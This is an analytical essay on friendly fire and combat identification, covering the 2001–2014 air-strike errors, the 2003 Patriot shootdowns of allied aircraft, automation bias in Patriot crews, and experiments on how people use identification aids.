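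An empty place on the map is even harder to interpret, because it means only that nobody has recently reported being there. An enemy may be there, or a civilian, an ally without a tracker, or a friendly vehicle whose radio has failed or whose icon is still three kilometres behind it. There may also be friendly soldiers on foot who left their only tracker in their vehicle.

The arithmetic is the same as for silent transponders. If a tenth of the groups in an area are enemies and the map omits a tenth of the friendly ones, a group found where the map shows no friendly unit has only about a 53% chance of being an enemy.

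The friendly units missing from the map also won't be spread evenly. If one allied battalion has no trackers, the map may be nearly perfect elsewhere but blank across that battalion's whole sector, where almost everyone is friendly. An average accuracy of 90% would be of little use to a pilot over that sector.

### Three air strikes

Aircrews rely heavily on positions that other people give them. In December 2001, an American air controller near Kandahar, in Afghanistan, used a GPS device to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban target. By the usual account, he then changed the battery, and the device restarted showing its own position. He passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. The bomb's guidance could not detect that the coordinates were the controller's own, but a simple comparison with his position would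 have revealed the mistake.

In March 2003 two American A-10 pilots attacked a column of British reconnaissance vehicles in southern Iraq and killed one soldier. The vehicles carried orange panels to show coalition aircraft that they were friendly. The pilots saw the orange and discussed what it might be, but decided that the panels were rockets because they believed no friendly forces were that far north. A-10s had killed nine British soldiers in armoured vehicles in 1991, and twelve years later a British crew still depended on a pilot recognising a coloured panel from the air.

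The third strike took place in Zabul province, Afghanistan, on 9 June 2014. American and Afghan soldiers were waiting for helicopters in a valley while a B-1 bomber circled overhead. At 7.22 p.m. their air controller gave the bomber's crew the positions of three friendly groups. Shortly before 7.50 one of the groups came under fire, and some of its members climbed a ridge about 150 metres away to fight back.

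U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) found that a message on the team's radio about friendly troops climbing a ridge did not reach everyone involved in choosing the target. The bomber's crew saw muzzle flashes on the ridge. The controller, more than a kilometre from the fighting, asked if the crew could also see infrared strobes, the flashing lights that marked friendly troops. They could not, and the controller took the men on the ridge for enemies. Two bombs killed all six men, five Americans and one Afghan.

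The crew were looking through a targeting pod, a camera system under the aircraft, that could not detect the strobes. The strobes gave off light at wavelengths of 0.81 to 0.91 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), but the pod detected markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. The pilots' night-vision goggles could pick up strobes up to 7,000 metres away, but the aircraft was more than 8,000 metres away. At least one man on the ridge was wearing a working strobe, and soldiers nearby could see it.

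The pod could not see strobes, but all four members of the crew believed that it could, as did the controller and many other airmen and ground troops. The relevant manuals did not mention the limitation. Minutes after the strike, as people on the ground began to fear that the bombs had hit friendly troops, the crew said again that their sensor could pick up strobes. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment had described a very similar mismatch between the infrared lights used in the Gulf War and the thermal sights on tanks.

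The crew's report of no strobes therefore contained no information about who was on the ridge. Suppose the controller had thought there was an even chance that the men were enemies. If the pod could detect 95% of friendly strobes, seeing none would have raised that chance to 95%:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Because the pod could not detect any, the probability should have stayed at 50%. A missing transponder reply is at least weak evidence, because working transponders normally answer.

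There were other chances to notice the mistake. The controller's strike request put the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target, but the last position they had reported was about 150 metres to the southeast. That position was still on the pod's screen, and nobody asked about the difference. The controller had not brought a computer with mapping software. The bomber took about 21 minutes and four passes to drop its bombs, while the crew struggled with weapon settings and bad radio links. Repeated reports that the troops were under "effective fire" made the strike seem urgent, though investigators could not tell whether the troops were still under effective fire when the bombs fell.

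People later argued over whether the pod or the people had caused the deaths. *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) describes how the television programme *60 Minutes* revived the question, while crews defended the equipment. Investigators had blamed the people on the ground and in the aircraft for communicating poorly and not following standard procedures. Those people made serious mistakes, and an accurate report of the climb would probably have prevented the strike whatever the pod could detect. But the controller did try to check for friendly troops. The check failed because neither the training nor the manuals had explained what the pod could detect, and nearly everyone shared a false belief about it that better discipline would not have corrected.

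### Did tracking reduce friendly fire?

Estimates of friendly fire differ so much for a single war that the reported fall between the Gulf War and the Iraq war that began in 2003 may reflect only a change in how casualties were counted. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2011) puts friendly fire at 49% of casualties in the Gulf War and 7% in the Iraq war. But it doesn't give the origin of these numbers, and official figures for 1991 put friendly fire at 17% of all dead and wounded. The estimates for Vietnam are even further apart. Stars and Stripes' *US military wants to stop friendly fire* (2003) gives 5 to 10% of deaths, the Army's wound survey found 11% of casualties from just four types of weapon, and StrategyPage gives 39% of casualties.

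Even perfect counts would leave a problem. The usual measure is:

friendly-fire share = friendly-fire deaths ÷ (friendly-fire deaths + other combat deaths)

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. If other causes had killed 465 people instead of 113, the same 35 deaths would have been 7% of the total. Roadside bombs killed many Americans in Iraq after 2003, so friendly fire's share of deaths could have fallen sharply even if no friendly-fire deaths were prevented.

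The fighting was different too. The ground war of 1991 lasted about 100 hours and sent large armoured formations across open desert, often at night. After the 2003 invasion, most American troops in Iraq were patrolling, guarding bases or searching buildings, so American tank units had fewer occasions to stumble upon one another.

Audits and tests mostly examined management and equipment. In 2001, GAO found that the Pentagon lacked the performance measures and central coordination needed to manage its combat identification programmes. In a March 2005 test, a version of the tracking system that used ground radios performed worse than the satellite version had in earlier trials. These findings don't show how many mistaken attacks tracking prevented. A convincing study would compare units with and without trackers in the same campaign, counting mistaken attacks and near misses per encounter between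 friendly units. None of the casualty figures comes from such a comparison.

The best evidence that tracking prevents friendly fire is still indirect. In the RAND study, knowing where friendly units and vehicles were could have prevented 15 of the 18 incidents. Apart from one shell that burst early, American artillery caused no friendly-fire casualties in the Gulf War, although it had been a leading cause in earlier wars. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that better navigation and communication might explain this, but it could not rule out luck. Blue Force Tracker probably prevented some deaths by showing units where their neighbours were, but it did not protect the allied aircraft that American Patriot batteries shot down during the 2003 invasion.

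## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking his F-16. Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, none of which did any damage.

In the shootdowns of 1988 and 1994, the attackers' equipment received correct information, but people misread it or did not use it. In 2003, the Patriot system itself displayed friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and its crews had little time to discover the error.

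### How Patriot tracks, classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion command post connects several batteries. Higher in the chain of command, an Air Force controller normally decides whether the batteries may fire at aircraft.

When the radar detects something, the computer opens a track. It compares the object's flight path and other characteristics, including any IFF reply, with criteria for different threats, and displays the result as a symbol. An operator can select the track with a joystick and open another display for details such as speed.

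Two settings control how much the computer does next, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The first determines whether an operator or the computer identifies each track. The second controls firing. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer ranks the threats but cannot launch until an operator agrees. In automatic engagement mode, it launches at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

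An operator who hesitates therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken launch mattered less in a nuclear war, and no airliners or returning bombers flew that high. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Its crews could turn the automatic mode on or off, but once it was on they had few ways to influence individual steps.

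When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. From 1988, engineers adapted the system to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control every step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and by 2002 it was the default in Army guidance.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing him and his navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry, which investigated alongside the US Army.

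The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they were meant to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base matched them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

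The battery sent the aircraft an encrypted Mode 4 query and got no reply. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. The Board concluded that the navigator had not disabled the transponder, deliberately or by accident, although news reports had blamed the airmen for leaving it off. There were procedures for returning with a broken transponder, but the airmen could not follow them without knowing that theirs had failed.

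The battery could not try Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may not have made much difference, though, since a power failure that stopped the Mode 4 replies could have stopped the Mode 1 replies too.

The missing IFF reply also had more influence than it should have. Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile already included the lack of a reply, so a crew that saw the missile symbol and then took the lack of a reply as confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice.

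Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The wrong classification also gave the crew authority to fire. Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but the rules allowed them to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Board found that these rules did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

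The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Board. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The Board's figure is probably more reliable, because the Board had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

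A smaller disagreement concerns the crew's experience. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, called them newly trained. The Board called them fully trained but said their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them for Iraq's particular weapons or for false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder failure for the misidentification. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This does not contradict the British findings, because a crew can follow inadequate rules correctly. But the American explanation focuses mainly on the one fault aboard the British aircraft, while the Board also listed the classification criteria, the rules, the training, the missing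 communications, the IFF procedures, the flight routes and misleading instructions to aircrew.

### The F-16

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, and the public summary covers the F-16 incident in only one sentence, stating that an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the battery had first tracked the fighter by mistake. By the usual account, the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody.

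Two misidentifications seem to have occurred. The battery treated a friendly fighter as a possible threat, and the pilot then assumed that a missile radar tracking his aircraft must be hostile. That assumption was dangerous with about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, but he could not check it with an IFF query because ground radars carried no transponder to answer one.

The public record does not show whether the F-16's transponder was working, what the Patriot crew saw, or whether either side tried the radio. It also gives no details of the rules under which the pilot fired. This evidence is not enough to divide the blame fairly. The incident shows that misidentifying a friendly aircraft as hostile can be dangerous even if the crew holds fire, because pilots may treat being tracked as the start of an attack.

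### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that American Patriot missiles were among his main worries, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala, in central Iraq, as he and another F/A-18 pilot flew back to their aircraft carrier.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's explanation. One Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command post ordered two missiles launched. Central Command's summary did not explain why a jet had looked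 like a much faster missile.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the second battery, Echo, but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for what happened. They told him that Echo's screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's own position. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it.

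The soldiers who shot down the Tornado lacked communications with others who might have caught their mistake. In this case, the communications worked, but they spread a mistake between units. The soldiers at two batteries and a command post were using the same type of radar and software and sharing their results, so their apparent agreement was not independent confirmation.

A safety measure adopted after the Tornado shootdown then made matters worse. Some units had put their launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look at each target before a missile could launch. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's engagements on 2 April gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. A target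 was already on the screen, so making the launchers ready had the same effect as ordering them to fire.

The rules did not require the battalion to ask a higher headquarters before firing at a ballistic missile. No public account establishes whether anyone queried White's aircraft or whether his transponder replied.

Checking the target's speed might have exposed the mistake, but Riggs's sources said the missiles launched before the crew could do so. About 100 miles further south, officers at a different battery saw the other F/A-18's symbol change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". They had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire to examine the flight data. The second pilot survived. If the sources were right, a human check worked that night when the crew had time to look at more than the symbol.

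In 2007 Hawley said, as Central Command had, that the computer had misclassified the jet. In 2017 he wrote instead that radar interference had created a false track where there was no object. The interceptor used its own small radar on the final approach to search for a ballistic missile. It failed to find one and found White's aircraft nearby.

The behaviour of the second jet's symbol fits misclassification better, because the symbol seems to have belonged to a real aircraft throughout. But Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not fully reconstruct the event. The difference matters for prevention because a reliable transponder might save a misclassified aircraft, but if the system is tracking an object that does not exist, there is no transponder to reply.

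An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had called the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How several radars can create a missile

Patriot crews had been seeing false missiles for weeks before the invasion. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait as soldiers watched what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

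An internal Army report described similar false tracks at a Patriot battery in Jordan before the war. Nobody passed this information to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. John Pike, a defence analyst who found the report on an Army website, blamed the number of radars feeding separate tracks into the system. The Army had up to 40 batteries in the region, and coalition partners had 22 more.

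Neither Pike nor the Army has published a full technical explanation, but two simple examples show how several radars could produce a track that none of them would produce alone.

In the first example, two radars follow one aircraft, and the second has a direction error of one degree. At a distance of 80 kilometres, that error moves the aircraft's reported position by about 1.4 kilometres:

80 km × tan(1°) ≈ 1.4 km

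If the computer matches both reports to the same aircraft, it can correct or average them. Otherwise, it may display two aircraft. It could also join a position from one radar to one that the other reports a second later. The aircraft would then appear to have moved about 1.4 kilometres in a second, roughly four times the speed of sound. Software normally compares many reports before it accepts such a jump, but the risk grows with the number of radars and aircraft.

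Interference can create a track without any aircraft. A radar measures distance by timing its echoes, so a pulse from a neighbouring radar can look like an echo from an object that isn't there. If the timing of the two radars drifts steadily, the false object appears to move. When the stray pulse arrives 7 microseconds earlier each second, the apparent speed is:

300,000 km/s × 0.000007 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.05 km/s

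That is about three times the speed of sound, which is as fast as the Iraqi missiles that Riggs described.

The Defense Science Board found that the military's air defence systems were still far from reliably matching tracks from different sensors. Simply connecting more batteries could therefore add to the confusion. An operator who sees four batteries tracking a missile needs to know whether four radars detected it separately or one battery sent its track to the other three.

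Crews also had little chance to practise recognising the false tracks, because Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them on the equipment.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

During the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Board rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

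Suppose that Patriot had falsely classified an aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. The expected number of false threats would have been:

41,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4

With the nine real missiles, that makes about 13 apparent threats, nearly a third of them friendly aircraft. If the errors occurred at random, the chance of having none that month would have been less than 2%. Yet the system would have handled 99.99% of sorties correctly, and a test with a few hundred aircraft would probably have found no errors.

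| Sorties falsely classified | False threats | Share of threats that are friendly, with 9 real missiles | With 900 real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |

*Hypothetical error rates applied to 41,000 sorties.*

The last column shows the kind of war in which Patriot's automatic mode made most sense. With hundreds of missiles arriving, almost every missile symbol would be real, and crews who stopped to question each one might let some through. In Iraq, the same software with the same error rate would have been far less trustworthy. The Defense Science Board made this criticism without the arithmetic, calling the automatic operating method suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for this war.

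Counting sorties also understates the difficulty, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft. If each of about 60 batteries had seen every sortie once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million observations. That is an upper limit, since no battery could see the whole region, but at that scale even an error rate of one in a million could have led to a shootdown.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* treats the shootdowns as an example of searching for a rare target among many harmless objects. It also suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado shootdown, though other systems might have prevented it. This may overstate automation's role, since a working transponder would have prevented the misclassification.

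### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how a crew could be alert at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the branch had reached the point where such shootdowns could happen. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the investigation files, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

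Hawley traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Operators became supervisors who watched a computer for hours and had to take over suddenly when it failed. People are poor at this because they lose concentration and struggle to work out what is happening when they are no longer in control.

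Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and neither crews' training nor their procedures covered it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged the belief that it would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. After the war, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and filled key positions with less experienced people.

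The training crews did receive concentrated on performing set drills quickly. An Army board of inquiry said that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. An operator who always agrees with the computer adds only a short delay.

Hawley called the result automation bias, but he mostly blamed the designers, trainers and commanders who had taught crews to trust the machine. He had a stake in this view, because he had warned about the automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. An Army investigator told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But the 1992 version was unpublished, so outsiders can't easily check how specific its predictions were.

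Later tests provide better support. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems from the war. Hawley's team saw training go badly beforehand, and the test again produced mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, dropped tracks and lost network connections. The crews had not mastered the system, even though everyone involved knew about the 2003 shootdowns.

### Trust, software or orders?

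If crews had believed everything on their screens, there would probably have been more than two shootdowns. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Many may have vanished before anyone could fire, or pointed towards places Patriot was not defending, but crews also rejected some. The day after White's death, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the display and held fire.

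"Uncritical trust" therefore describes some decisions better than others. Fifteen simultaneous missiles looked suspicious, especially the day after a shootdown. But the symbol for White's aircraft came with a launch point, an impact point and apparent confirmation from other batteries, and according to Riggs's sources, it looked unlike any false track the crew had seen. A well-trained crew would have been more likely to check the track's speed, but even a sceptical operator might have found it convincing.

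Trust is also hard to distinguish from obedience. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to fire quickly at anti-radiation missiles, and the rules permitted them to. Their decision would have looked the same if they had doubted the symbol but followed their training anyway. Laboratory studies can separate these possibilities by varying a machine's reliability and what people know about it, which an inquiry into a single shootdown cannot do.

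*Machine Failing* (2024) focuses on software more than on the operators. It argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents, and uses the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles could have saved the Tornado however much the crew trusted the computer. Users in Jordan and Kuwait found the false tracks before the invasion, but nobody corrected them in time. Hawley agrees with much of this. He complained that the Pentagon leaves most realistic testing until a system is nearly finished, when it is too late to change the basic design.

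The disagreement is mainly about what to fix first. Better software would reduce the number of false missiles that crews see, but some would remain, and crews might trust the improved system even more. Better training would help operators catch mistakes, but only if the display showed them useful evidence early enough. For the Tornado, the software criteria look more important than the crew's trust, because the crew received no identification reply and had little outside information to check the symbol against. For White's aircraft, the order to make the launchers ready matters at least as much as the software or the crew's trust. An officer with the same doubts and the same screen might have held fire if the launchers could have been made ready without releasing the missiles.

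Critics of Patriot's speed must also account for its record against missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of its nine missile engagements as certain successes and the ninth as probable, and judged the missile defence a "substantial success". According to Riggs, Army commanders said the first interception protected 4,000 soldiers and about 100 helicopters.

Patriot's targets were easier than some it might face. Iraq fired no Scuds, and the missiles it used were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* also reports that crews let six other Iraqi weapons pass because of where they were going to land. The interceptions still show that fast, highly automated firing had value.

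A simple calculation shows why. If a missile would kill 100 people and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, firing saves lives on average whenever the probability that the target is a missile exceeds:

2 ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 2%

By that standard, even the hypothetical system with four false threats and nine real ones would justify firing at every symbol. But this assumes that the crew must fire immediately or never. If checking the speed takes five seconds and the crew has 30, it can often avoid killing the airmen without letting the missile through. Patriot's nine successes are therefore a good reason to let crews fire quickly, but they do little to justify firing before a check the crew has time to make.

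The same calculation gives a different result for the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile would have threatened mainly the battery, so there were fewer lives to weigh against those of the two airmen.

### What the forces changed

The most immediate change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved each engagement. This protected aircraft but could have been disastrous against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against them. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

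Britain concentrated on making sure that crews would know if their transponder failed. The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to come on for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

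The Defense Science Board wanted the United States to fix Mode 4, which had performed "very poorly" in the war and in many earlier exercises. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better information sharing and more control for Patriot operators. Its members were puzzled that a known problem had never attracted enough support for a proper solution.

Engineers gave Patriot a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents automatic firing until an operator explicitly approves an engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (*Armed Forces Journal*, 2011) describes it as a replacement for putting launchers on standby. It separates preparing the launchers from permitting them to fire, which the order on 2 April had confused.

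The Army also tested a larger battalion command centre, modelled partly on the control rooms of Aegis ships. It could bring more people and information to a decision that had previously depended on two soldiers in a truck. Training began to include situations like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to question the computer's classification.

These changes addressed real weaknesses, but training improved less than the equipment. Units could buy extra simulators, but the Army mostly kept the same teaching methods and training time. It also kept moving people to other jobs before they could become experts. By 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

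### Patriot and Aegis

The Army could have used Patriot differently. CSET compared it with the Navy's Aegis, which has similar modes, including one in which it can fire without a human command. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews to trust it, while the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, even when the computer could do it, and taught them that their equipment might be wrong.

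CSET concluded that an organisation's rules and training can encourage or discourage automation bias, but that neither approach prevents every mistake. The US Navy was more sceptical of automation than the Army, but the crew of its cruiser *Vincennes* still shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988.

The comparison can't establish which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents and the two services had different tasks. A ship's crew protects a single valuable target and trains together on board, while a Patriot battery may arrive in a new country with part of its equipment missing. A fair test would also need to count how often each service's crews caught the computer's mistakes and how often they overruled it when it was right.

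The Navy's scepticism also had limits. A 1991 Navy training manual that CSET quotes warned that a missing IFF reply could mean faulty equipment, and advised getting more aircraft to look at the contact. If there was no time for that, sailors were to assume the contact was an enemy.

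## What experiments show about people using identification aids

Experimenters can show the same targets to hundreds of people, change one property of an identification aid and count the mistakes, whereas an accident investigator has only one event and witnesses who may face charges over it. Psychologists and military researchers have run such experiments for more than thirty years, mostly with students, members of the public and small groups of soldiers. They have found that an aid can make people more willing to fire without making them better at telling friends from enemies. They disagree about whether people trust these aids too much or too little, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they ran the experiments.

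### Telling targets apart and deciding to fire

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, measures these two abilities separately. Suppose a gunner has to call each target an enemy or a friend. His hit rate, H, is the share of enemies he calls enemies. His false-alarm rate, F, is the share of friends he calls enemies. The hit rate alone shows little about how well he tells enemies from friends, because a gunner who calls every target an enemy has a hit rate of 100%.

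The calculation converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, written z. A rate of 50% gives a z of zero, higher rates give positive numbers and lower rates give negative ones. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The sensitivity, d', measures how well the gunner tells enemies from friends. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence he demands before he calls something an enemy. A negative criterion means that he leans towards firing, and a positive one that he leans towards holding fire. For a gunner who recognises 95% of enemies and mistakes 10% of friends for enemies:

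d' = 1.645 − (−1.282) ≈ 2.93

c = −(1.645 − 1.282) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.18

| | d' | c | Enemies fired on | Friends fired on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 2.93 | −0.18 | 95% | 10% |
| Aid makes him readier to fire | 2.93 | −0.68 | 98% | 22% |
| Aid makes him more cautious | 2.93 | +0.32 | 87% | 4% |
| Aid helps him tell targets apart | 3.50 | −0.18 | 97% | 6% |

*Illustrative figures.*

If an aid only makes the gunner more willing to shoot, he fires on three more of every hundred enemies but more than twice as many friends. Such changes may not show up in overall accuracy. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, the cautious gunner is right about 92% of the time, almost the same as without an aid, but he fires on fewer than half as many friends.

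In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Canadian defence researchers Bryant and Smith (2009) found that uncertain cues about a target changed how readily people fired in simulated engagements but not how well they told targets apart.

### The Navy's response to the *Vincennes* shootdown

After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that simulated part of an Aegis cruiser's control room and ran naval teams through crowded and ambiguous situations.

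*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes first tests in which existing systems served even experienced officers poorly. The scenarios were peacekeeping operations near a coast, where a ship's crew has to pick out a few possible attackers among many harmless contacts. This result makes it harder to blame inexperience alone for what happened on *Vincennes*.

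The researchers then designed displays around the way such officers seemed to think. An experienced officer often matches a situation to a pattern he remembers and acts on the first good match. When nothing matches, he builds a story that explains the evidence. A display can help him do this by keeping facts that don't fit the story in view. If he believes an aircraft is an attacking fighter, for example, the display should also show him that it has been climbing for five minutes.

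People involved in the programme later called their own work in its first seven years highly successful, because it had shown that training and better displays each improved the performance of combat teams. They spent the last two years of the programme studying what happened when teams had both. A related experiment found that training changed how teams performed, but that the level of simulated stress had no clear effect. It seems more likely that a laboratory can't produce much stress, since participants don't expect to die, than that stress matters less than people assume.

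### Distrust after a mistake

Researchers who study automation use "misuse" for relying on an aid too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. How much reliance is appropriate depends partly on how accurate the person is without the aid. With no other information, a soldier who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to an aid that is right 90% of the time and overrule one that is right 60% of the time. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) tested people with aids that were right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The study was meant to help the Army predict how gunners would use query devices like the one it was then developing for tanks.

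Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

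Experiments have also found people underusing an aid when it gives its answer only after they have decided. In one experiment, 67% of college students chose to ignore the aid. This complicates the advice that a person checking a machine should judge the raw evidence before learning the machine's answer. Judging the evidence first protects the person's independence, which the F-15 pilots over Iraq lacked, but someone who has already decided may reject a correct warning.

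People sometimes abandon a decision they have already committed to, though. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to identify enemy combatants and civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed both their identification and their decision. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and people trusted a more human-like robot only slightly more.

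The most likely reason for the conflict is that the images in this experiment were hard to judge. A person who is unsure what he saw has little reason to resist a confident contradiction. If that is right, asking the person to judge first protects well against a faulty machine only when he has good evidence of his own.

### Aids that can recognise only friends

Most of these aids gave an answer for every target, but a military query device reports only "friend" or "unknown". Like a silent transponder, "unknown" can mean either an enemy or a friend the device failed to recognise. If half the targets are friends, an unknown target has a 91% chance of being an enemy when the device recognises 90% of friends, but only a 71% chance when it recognises 60%. Soldiers should therefore be much more cautious about treating an "unknown" as an enemy when the device recognises fewer friends.

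Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people make this adjustment. Twenty-four participants carried out a simulated identification task alone and with aids of different reliability, and half of them knew how reliable each aid was. The researchers measured reliance by how far the aid moved a participant's criterion. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their criterion more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. Reliance was also correlated with how much people trusted the aid's answers, but not with how reliable they believed it to be. Telling soldiers how reliable a device is may therefore not be enough if they do not trust it.

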